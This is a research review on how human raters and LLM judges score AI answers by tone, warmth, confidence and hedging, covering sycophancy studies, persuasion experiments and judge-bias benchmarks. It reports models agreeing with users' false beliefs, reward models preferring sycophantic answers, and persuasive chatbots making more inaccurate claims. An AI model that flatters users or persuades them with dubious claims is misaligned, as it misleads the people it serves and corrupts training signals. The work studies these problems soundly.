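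Participants rated the approving model's answers 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, or about 9%. They also trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. But they were also more convinced afterward that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends, so they may have given higher ratings to answers that made their judgment worse.

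Warmer wording is unlikely to explain most of this preference. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the full hidden instructions, and both versions asked for a "polite, respectful, and empathic tone". The versions differed in their verdict, which is content rather than tone. The experiment also lacked a neutral model, so the gap could reflect dislike of disapproval as much as enjoyment of praise. The researchers explain that a neutral midpoint is hard to create because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

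In another experiment, 801 participants read AI-written replies to written dilemmas. Researchers told them that either a person or an AI had written the replies. Participants rated the replies' quality lower when they believed an AI had written them, in line with the findings of Ruben and colleagues. But approving replies influenced their judgment of the conflict about equally whichever source they were told.

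### Well-written agreement with a false belief

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 266 common misconceptions because, unlike moral verdicts on family quarrels, these can be checked against facts. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared a sycophantic answer that argued convincingly for the false belief, a short correction without details, and a longer correction that explained the mistake.

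Crowdworkers compared the sycophantic answer with the longer correction, making five choices for each pair without being able to look anything up. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, meaning those to which the model Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true. These raters were not the users who held the false beliefs, so the answers did not flatter them personally, whereas the participants in the conflict study were hearing about their own behavior. The raters' mistakes suggest that they could not always tell a good argument from a false one.

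The researchers also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the sycophantic answer higher than the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the longer correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure isn't a reliable measure of flattery, because the reward model may have favored detail. The short corrections, which people wrote, offered no explanation, while the sycophantic answers included full arguments. The comparison with the longer corrections was also uneven. To imitate a very capable but sycophantic model, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 candidates for each sycophantic answer and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. Their results show that polished false answers can beat true ones, but not how much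 of the polish was tone.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in choices that people had already made. They took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic, and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. They then fitted a statistical model of the form

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

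Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is that feature's weight. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

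This analysis accounts for truthfulness, unlike Zhou and colleagues' simple counts of hedges. But the labels came from GPT-4, which would mark a false answer as truthful if it missed a well-phrased error. In that case, some of the apparent reward for agreement could come from other differences between the answers.

### Whether warmth makes people forgive mistakes

Warmth could raise the rating of a wrong answer in two ways. It might add the same bonus to every answer, so that a warm wrong answer could overtake a plain correct one. Or it might reduce the penalty for being wrong, which is what forgiving a mistake would mean. If Q is the average rating, the amount of forgiveness is

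[Q(warm, wrong) − Q(plain, wrong)] − [Q(warm, correct) − Q(plain, correct)]

A positive result means that warmth helps wrong answers more than correct ones. The question matters in practice because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less reliable, so raters would have more mistakes to catch.

None of the experiments above varied warmth and factual correctness independently. The closest is another study by Cheng and colleagues, in which 804 participants each read one of four dilemmas from an online forum and imagined having posted it. Forum users had judged all four posters to be in the wrong. Each participant then saw one reply, written in a neutral or warm style, that either agreed with that judgment or sided with the poster. The warm replies sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you".

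The table shows how much each reply's quality rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, differed from that of the neutral, critical reply. The estimates come from the preprint by Cheng and colleagues. The figure for the warm, approving reply is the sum of the separate estimates for approval, warmth and their combination.

| Verdict | Neutral style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, in line with the forum | 0 | +0.26 |
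| Approving, against the forum | +0.64 | +0.48 |

If the forum's judgment counts as correct, warmth raised the rating of the correct verdict by 0.26 points and lowered that of the wrong one by 0.16. This gives a forgiveness score of −0.42, whereas a positive score would suggest that warmth excused mistakes. The confidence interval runs from −0.90 to 0.05, so the true value could be close to zero. The warmth bonus for the critical reply was also statistically uncertain, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.59. In the neutral style, approval clearly raised quality ratings, by between 0.30 and 0.97 points.

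Trust in the model's morality showed a similar pattern. Warmth raised it by 0.41 points when the reply was critical and lowered it by 0.22 points when the reply was approving. Friendliness may soften criticism but make approval seem insincere, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

The rewriting also changed content as well as style. In a dilemma about announcing a pregnancy soon after a sister-in-law's miscarriage, the neutral critical reply suggested that such insensitivity might explain why the poster was not close to the family. The warm critical reply left out that accusation and added that the poster probably meant no harm. Some of the warmth bonus may therefore have come from a milder judgment. Reasonable people can also disagree with a forum about a family conflict, so participants who preferred the approving reply had not necessarily missed an error.

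A direct test of whether warmth makes raters forgive wrong answers would vary warmth and correctness independently, using questions that have checkable answers. The raters would have to be people who could plausibly notice the mistakes, because someone who rates a wrong answer highly without knowing it is wrong isn't forgiving the error.

### Anxious, sad, angry and spoken answers

These experiments all concern friendly or sympathetic wording, so they don't show how people would rate an AI answer that itself sounded anxious, sad or angry. The critical replies don't show this either, because a reply can criticize in an affectionate tone, as the warm critical ones did.

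When Ovsyannikova and colleagues collected compassion ratings, they asked, as one of three questions, how well a reply reflected the emotional state in the account. A sorrowful reply to a bereaved person would presumably score well on that question, while the same sorrow in a reply about bus times would seem odd. Ratings of fearful replies are harder to predict because readers may treat the fear as information. A parent who asks about the incubation period of chickenpox and first reads "what a frightening wait" might conclude that the illness is more dangerous than they had thought. An experimenter would need to ask participants what they believed after reading the answer, as well as how they rated it.

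Emotion in speech also depends on pitch, pace and loudness, which text cannot convey. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, compared ratings of the same AI answers in text and in a synthetic voice. The main study covered 100 prompts with two answers each, and about nine people rated each answer in each form. Readers and listeners gave the same answer the higher average rating for 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

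Some of that disagreement is noise, since even an average of nine ratings is imprecise, and agreement rose when the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner. But hearing the answers did change some preferences. The effect varied significantly between prompts and favored neither answer overall. Length also helped an answer less with listeners than with readers. The researchers used a single voice, chosen for its neutral delivery, so these differences come from listening rather than from emotion in the voice. Developers who train voice assistants on ratings of written answers may therefore be using preferences that listeners do not share, even when the voice is neutral.

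## What persuasion research finds about confident and emotional speakers

Many older psychology experiments on confident and expressive speakers, like newer ones on persuasion by AI, measured belief rather than ratings. The two can differ because a listener can enjoy a speaker without changing their mind.

### The confidence heuristic

People tend to assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, called this assumption the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, they asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. Students tended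 to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many correct predictions students thought the advisers had made.

This preference can be a mistake. Suppose two advisers both expect ten stocks to rise, and seven do. One gives each stock a 70% chance of rising, and the other gives each a 95% chance. The Brier score, a common penalty for such forecasts, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the stock rises and 0 if it does not. The moderate adviser's penalty is 0.21 and the extreme adviser's is about 0.27, so the moderate forecasts are better, even though the extreme ones sound more expert.

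Not everyone relies on the confidence heuristic. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when the situation was highly certain and strong confidence was presumably justified.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

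Confidence can count against speakers once listeners learn that it was misplaced. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one about a car accident. Participants at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. They then learned that both witnesses had made a mistake unrelated to the accident, about what they had been doing earlier that day, and now found the hesitant witness more credible. The mistake showed that the confident witness could be sure of something false.

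In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) asked participants to choose between two witnesses who contradicted each other about an accident. Credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had been justified, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. The researchers conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well the two match in a particular speaker.

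Listeners who cannot check a claim never learn whether the speaker's confidence was justified. Relying on confidence as a sign of accuracy should therefore mislead people most on unfamiliar topics and with speakers whose record they do not know. Even when listeners can check, it takes some effort to remember how sure the speaker sounded about each claim. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six considered both confidence and accuracy, but only adults gave less credence to informants whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

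### The Dr. Fox lectures

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published a study in which an actor gave a lecture with almost no content. As Ware and Williams (1974) recount in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, the researchers coached him to mix double talk, invented words and contradictory statements with humor, and introduced him as Dr. Fox. According to the forum post *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, his listeners were 55 professionals in three groups. They rated the lecture favorably, but no group heard a better lecture for comparison, and the researchers did not test what anyone had learned.

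Ware and Williams then ran a controlled experiment with the same actor. He recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory, covering 26, 14 or 4 teaching points in either an expressive or a flat style. The expressive style combined enthusiasm, humor, friendliness and charisma, so warmth was only part of it. The researchers padded the thinner lectures with unrelated examples and circular discussion. They analyzed results from 207 students, who each watched one randomly assigned lecture, rated it on 18 questions and took a 26-question test. The table gives the average total rating and average number of correct answers.

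| Teaching points | Rating, expressive | Rating, flat | Test score, expressive | Test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Ratings of the expressive lectures did not differ significantly with the amount of content. The expressive lecture with 4 points scored higher than the flat lecture with 26, although chance could explain that gap.

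Students who watched those two lectures did equally well on the test, which complicates the apparent finding that style outweighed substance. If each question had four options, a student who knew four answers and guessed the rest would score 9.5 on average. By the same calculation, students learned about eight points from the full expressive lecture and only four from the full flat one. The flat lecturer covered far more material than his students learned, so his lower rating was partly deserved.

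In 1982, Marsh and Ware reanalyzed data from this series of experiments and found that the effect of expressiveness depended on students' motivation. In one version, students knew they would take a test and earn rewards for correct answers. Expressiveness then raised only their ratings of the lecturer's enthusiasm, while content affected their ratings of his knowledge and organization. Without rewards, expressiveness affected all five kinds of rating. In the same year, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry combined the results of all known Dr. Fox experiments and found that expressiveness had a substantial effect on overall ratings and a small one on learning. The reverse was true of content.

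Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the original study with the same video. Students again rated the lecture highly, but they did not believe they had learned from it. High satisfaction ratings therefore do not show whether students were fooled by a talk or only enjoyed it.

Expressive teaching can also improve learning. *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements* (Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,465 participants in which expressive teachers received better ratings and their students learned more. Incentives for good performance raised test results to the same level, which suggests that expressiveness works partly by making students try harder. In real courses, however, *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) found no relationship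 between students' ratings of their teachers and how much the students learned.

### Frightening messages and frightened speakers

A message can frighten listeners even if the speaker does not sound afraid. A doctor who calmly describes lung cancer may alarm a smoker, and a speaker can sound nervous without alarming anyone. Psychologists call a message that uses fear to persuade a fear appeal, and have tested many, often in health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people in total. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when the message also assured people that they could do something effective about the danger.

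Those results concern frightening content. Researchers know much less about speakers who themselves sound afraid. The adviser, witness and lecture experiments compared confident with hesitant speakers and lively with flat ones, but did not isolate fear. A fearful tone might make the danger seem more real, as in the chickenpox example, or make the speaker seem unsure and therefore less credible. Evidence on fear appeals cannot show which effect would be stronger.

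### Facts and feelings in persuasion by AI

Experiments on persuasion by AI have found that facts usually change opinions more than personal or emotional appeals do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Each model tried to persuade participants of an assigned position, following one of eight randomly chosen instructions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

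An instruction to offer facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two psychological techniques, appealing to participants' moral values and drawing out their views before making arguments, did worse than the basic instruction.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions. Among models their developers had already trained for release, it explained 75%. These figures describe differences between conditions, not the share of total opinion change caused by facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization, such as giving the model a participant's own reasons for their view, added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. None of the eight instructions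 was specifically an emotional appeal, so emotion's share cannot be estimated from this study.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in US, Canadian and Polish elections, and analyzed 27 persuasion strategies that the chatbots used. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and the previous one, report that factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. The chatbots used emotional appeals less, and these were less persuasive. The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, so facts and emotional appeals were not tested on equal terms. But Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that the persuasive effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using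 facts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two other studies in which messages appeared to be less persuasive when the instructions called for emotion than when they called for logical reasoning.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least of eight strategies, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that used vivid imagery and talk of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage did at least as well as facts, increasing signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points. The best strategy let the model combine all the others and added 23.7 points. The emotional strategy changed the arguments as well as the wording, and it aimed to arouse feelings in the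 listener, so it does not isolate tone either.

### Accuracy and confident wording

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

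One method in this study resembles preference training. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score. For two open-weight Llama models, this method increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained to score belief change, so nothing in its training penalized false claims that people accepted.

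The false claims probably weren't what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. It seems likelier that models made more mistakes as they produced more claims, and that participants mostly didn't notice.

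*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including elite debaters, and tested whether participants noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with accurate ones.

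AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then coached the debaters and limited the AI to human writing speed and message length. The limits reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. After both changes, the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive.

Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not shrink its lead. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison with people paid to persuade, had linked part of AI's advantage to emphatic wording. The newer result makes that explanation less likely to hold in general. But the newer study did not vary confident wording at random, so such wording could still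 make one message more persuasive than another with the same facts.

### Persuading a listener and rating an answer

The confidence heuristic probably affects raters too. Price and Stone's students evaluated two advisers, much as a rater compares two answers. Chatbot Arena's voters do not know which models they are judging, so they cannot distrust one for its past mistakes. A rater who spots a mistake in a confident answer might mark it down heavily, as participants did with the confident witness. But the rater has to notice the mistake first, and Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers.

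Paying raters does not necessarily make them less susceptible to a speaker's style. Rewards did so for the students who watched Dr. Fox, but those rewards depended on correct answers. A rater who earns a flat fee per comparison has a reason to work quickly, and checking facts takes time. Training may help if it teaches raters to judge accuracy separately from how much they enjoyed an answer, a distinction that Peer and Babad's students could make when asked.

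Other findings transfer less well to rating AI answers. Fear appeals work by making people want to avoid a danger, but a paid labeler reading a stranger's medical question is not in danger. An expressive lecturer can help students learn by keeping them listening, but a chatbot's answer may take only seconds to read. Convincing a rater that an answer is good also differs from changing someone's opinion on a policy, because the rater may have no opinion to begin with.

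When the researchers in the 2026 comparison with debaters limited the AI's speed and message length, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI understood them fell by only 6 to 7 points. Raters may therefore reward an answer for containing many claims, even when some are false. An experiment on tone needs to keep both the length and the number of claims constant, or a preference for detail could look like a preference for a confident or caring voice.

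## Experiments in which language models judge emotional and hedged answers

LLM judges tend to mark emotional answers down. In the main tests they did so even when the emotion was cheerful, although people generally like a positive tone. They also penalize hedging. In one test, the weakest judge chose an unhedged wrong answer over a hedged right one more than half the time. The hedging tests are more informative about correctness because they pair right answers with wrong ones, while the emotion tests compare two correct answers.

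### How CALM tests for a reaction to tone

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for twelve possible biases in LLM judges, including one concerning emotional tone. Most of the tests change something that should not affect a verdict, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the verdict changes.

For that test, the researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, math and science questions that have definite answers, along with the official answer to each. They asked it to write two new answers to each question, of about equal length. Both had to be correct and complete, but one had to be clearer, more coherent and more satisfying to the user. A judge compared the two. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its content, length and conclusion, and the judge compared this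 version with the other answer, which was unchanged.

The consistency rate and the robustness rate summarize the results. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers. When it receives the same 100 prompts again, it repeats 98 of its verdicts, so its consistency rate is 0.98. When it receives the prompts with an angry version of each better answer, only 30 verdicts match the original ones, so its robustness rate is 0.30. In symbols, for N pairs,

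CR = (1/N) Σ 1[y′ᵢ = yᵢ]

RR = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ]

Here yᵢ is the first verdict on pair i, y′ᵢ is the verdict on the identical prompt, and ŷᵢ is the verdict after the rewrite. The bracket equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't.

### Results for the judges of 2024

Ye and colleagues tested six models: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4 and Qwen2-72B. Their robustness rates for tone, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the tone of an answer changed, ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. Their consistency rates, the share that stayed the same when the models judged unchanged answers again, were at least 0.97, so random changes of verdict explain very little of the effect.

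The overall rates average over two situations with very different results. When the emotional answer was the worse one, robustness was between 0.87 and 0.99. When it was the better one, five of the six judges changed most of their verdicts for sad, angry and fearful rewrites, while ChatGPT kept about 65% of its verdicts under each of those tones. Fear had the largest effect, with a median robustness of 0.27, and cheerfulness had the smallest, with 0.73.

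In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged two answers to the question of whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". It first preferred a formal answer to a chatty one that described words as buddies on a page. When the formal answer was rewritten in an angry tone, Claude still called it "more direct and technically precise", but chose the chatty one because the confrontational tone might put users off. Both versions of the formal answer wrongly placed "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". Claude missed this error and called both versions accurate.

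### The retest of October 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran CALM's tests on newer judges. For tone, they reused the rewrites released by Ye and colleagues, which cover 150 questions. Each question has eight altered versions, with each of the four tones applied to one answer or the other. The better answer always comes first in CALM's released data, so a judge that favors the first position would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore put the better answer first in only half of the pairs.

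They tested five LLM judges from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for comparison. The robustness rates of these two older models were almost the same as in 2024, with GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.81 (0.80 in 2024) and GPT-4o at 0.69 (0.70 in 2024).

The study focused on typed decision models, a newer kind of judge. These models receive a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option, without writing any text. Most are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. They resemble reward models, except that they receive both answers together instead of scoring each one alone. The eight tested cost about 37 times less per verdict than the LLM judges of 2026, so developers may use them for very large numbers of comparisons.

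Lukassen and colleagues also introduced a measure that separates the effect of a change in wording from random changes of verdict. They call it the excess:

E = CR − RR

In the example above, the excess is 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68, so the angry tone changed 68 more verdicts per 100 than repetition alone did. The measure slightly understates the effect of tone when a judge is inconsistent, because a random change can cancel one caused by tone. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts at random and a tone independently changes 20%, then 26% of verdicts will differ from the original, and the excess will be 16 points instead of 20.

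The correction changes how the judges compare. Typed decision models rarely change a verdict at random, which helps their robustness scores. The median one does better than the median LLM judge of 2026 on robustness in eight of eleven tests, but on excess in only three.

The researchers counted a reaction as a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lay above 5 points. By that rule, all fifteen judges were biased in the tone test. The excess was between 29 and 38 points for the LLM judges of 2026 and between 24 and 39 points for the typed decision models. These figures again average the cases where the better answer was emotional and the cases where the worse answer was. The next table separates the two and shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

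| Judge | Original answers | Emotion on the better answer | Emotion on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Median LLM judge of 2026 | 97% | 30% | 99% |
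| Median typed decision model | 99% | 42% | 100% |

Adding emotion to the worse answer made almost no difference because the judges already rejected nearly all of those answers, leaving little room for a further penalty. If the newer judges had liked emotional wording, they would have chosen the worse answer more often when it was emotional, but they did not. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo chose it slightly more often.

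GPT-3.5 Turbo also reacted least to emotion in the better answer, but this is weak evidence that it is a good judge. In another test, the researchers gave the judges answers with deliberately nonsensical reasoning, and GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the nonsense in about a third of cases. It may react less to tone because it reacts less to how answers are written in general.

The table below gives median robustness rates when the better answer was the emotional one. The 2024 figures are medians of the six rates that Ye and colleagues report for each tone.

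| Tone of the better answer | Six judges of 2024 | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sad | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fearful | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Angry | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The newer LLM judges were no more robust to any of the tones than the older ones, and anger replaced fear as the most damaging tone. The first two columns are only roughly comparable, because the groups contain different kinds of model and the original study may have used more questions, but the differences between them rule out a large improvement.

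Position bias, unlike bias from emotional tone, nearly disappeared in the newer LLM judges. When the two answers swapped places, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an excess of 37 points and GPT-4o had one of 21, but none of the five newer judges exceeded 6. The study does not explain this difference. A possible reason is that an answer never deserves credit for coming first, whereas developers may have seen nothing wrong with a judge that penalizes an angry math solution.

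The typed decision models had a position bias, but their reaction to tone seems to come from the language models they are built on. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Each had an excess of 29 points for tone, compared with 35 for Qwen itself.

### Whether the penalty is a mistake

"Accuracy" in these tests means choosing the clearer of two correct answers. The fall from 97% to 30% therefore shows that judges usually stopped preferring the clearer answer once it was rewritten in an emotional tone. It does not show that judges accept false answers when the true ones sound emotional.

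Some of that loss may be deserved. One question asks for the combined price of two cars, and the angry version of the better answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" It keeps all the working but insults the user, and the judges had instructions to consider helpfulness. The rewriting may also have made the explanations harder to follow. GPT-4-Turbo had to add emotion without changing the length, so exclamations and laments probably replaced some of the explanation.

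Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that measuring how much of the effect comes from tone would require equally clear rewrites. They also found that judges tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. When a typed decision model changed its verdict in the tone test, a 2026 LLM judge also changed its verdict in about three quarters of cases, compared with 12% when the decision model did not. The rewrites that changed the most verdicts may have been the worst-written ones. But some of this agreement follows from the test's design, because half of the prompts put the emotion in the worse answer, and every judge kept almost all of its verdicts on those prompts.

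The results for cheerful answers are harder to defend as good judgment, because a cheerful solution to a math problem need not insult anyone. The median LLM judge of 2026 still changed 44% of its verdicts when the better answer was made cheerful. The worse answer was often poor. In a problem about the price of a pen, it includes "boom, you got the mag price" and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude". A judge that prefers an answer like this to a clear but cheerful one is not simply enforcing a sober style.

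A further experiment with the typed decision models supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked for six separate judgments, each based on one criterion. Across all the tone prompts, emotion lowered the average probability of preferring an answer by 0.26 when the criterion was helpfulness and by 0.25 when it was accuracy. The rewrites kept the final results, so a judge that could separate tone from content should have shown a much smaller drop on accuracy. However, each question still asked which answer was better and gave the criterion only as something to consider, so a justified dislike of the tone could have affected all six judgments.

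The most likely explanation is that judges reasonably mark down rude and muddled explanations but also penalize emotional wording in technical answers more generally. How much of the penalty is tone bias depends on the purpose of the rating. Marking down an angry tone is fair when rating a children's tutor, but misleading when testing which model explains mathematics more clearly.

Two additions to the design would help separate these effects. People could judge the same pairs, which would show whether human readers also find the emotional versions less clear. The researchers could also use Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method, so that both versions pass through the rewriter.

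Ye and colleagues suggest that language models may have inherited the human tendency to let emotions guide judgments. That could explain why tone affects the models' judgments. It less easily explains why they penalize cheerfulness, since people in the experiments on empathy usually gave warm replies higher ratings.

The subject of the questions may explain more. CALM tests tone only on its math and science questions, where emotion is rarely useful, although it also contains 439 prompts on topics from computer code to role play. Emotion could be more useful in an answer to a grieving user who asks how to close her father's bank account. Lukassen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to tasks in which a judge stands in for a person's impression of an answer. The four tones also don't include one that quite matches warmth, which expresses care for the user. A cheerful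 answer expresses a good mood, and it would be cold as a reply to the grieving daughter.

### Scores for single answers

A judge that compares two good answers has to choose one, so even a slight dislike of a tone can decide the verdict. Scoring each answer separately gives a better measure of how large the penalty is. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score answers from 1 to 10. They took 50 highly rated answers and had GPT-4o write eleven altered versions of each, with changes such as extra length, emotional wording, irrelevant details or a factual error.

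Almost all kinds of alteration lowered the average score. The judges reacted less to changes of style, which the researchers take to include tone, than to more explicit changes such as false references. Extra length lowered GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 8.78, while a factual error lowered it to 4.00. A factual error also lowered GPT-5.1's average from 9.20 to 3.38. If the penalty for tone is closer to the one for length than to the one for factual errors, tone could decide between two correct answers but would seldom make a correct answer score below a wrong one.

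The scores may understate the penalties for style. Gao and colleagues kept an altered answer only if a judge based on GPT-4o still gave it a high score, and had the rest revised, so the lowest-scoring versions never entered the test. This filter is also hard to reconcile with the low scores for answers with factual errors, which GPT-4o itself gave an average of 4.00 in the final test.

### Hedges and expressions of certainty

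The evidence on correctness is more direct for wording that expresses confidence or doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* presents EMBER, a benchmark with two parts. The first has 823 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and each answer can be plain, confident or hedged. The second has 2,000 answers by AI systems, and the judge decides whether each one is correct after seeing the question and a reference answer.

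The researchers took the twenty most common expressions of certainty and the twenty most common hedges from Zhou and colleagues, and used each about as often as language models use it. GPT-4o inserted them into the answers. People then checked that the edited answers sounded natural and corrected a few percent of them.

The table shows how often five judges picked the correct answer from a pair. The judges were told to choose the correct answer, not the more pleasant or useful one.

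| Judge | Both plain | Correct hedged, wrong plain | Correct hedged, wrong confident | Correct confident, wrong plain | Correct plain, wrong confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% | 67.4% | 84.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 93.9% |
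| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 95.1% |

Hedging the correct answer made every judge less accurate. Tone outweighed correctness for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which chose the unhedged wrong answer in more than half of the pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only five percentage points, to 88%.

All five judges also chose a correct answer less often when it sounded confident than when it was plain, and a confident wrong answer lost more often than a plain wrong one. The people in the trust experiments relied on plain and confident openings about equally, whereas these judges preferred plain wording to confident wording and confident wording to hedges. If a developer used such judges to label training data, the labels would favor plain statements over both "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure".

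Hedges changed judges' verdicts even when the judges could check an answer against a reference. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4's correct answers, the share that Llama 3 8B judged correct fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, and the share that GPT-4o judged correct fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. Both judges also rejected more of the wrong answers when hedges were added, so hedging made them more likely to mark answers incorrect but no better at telling right from wrong.

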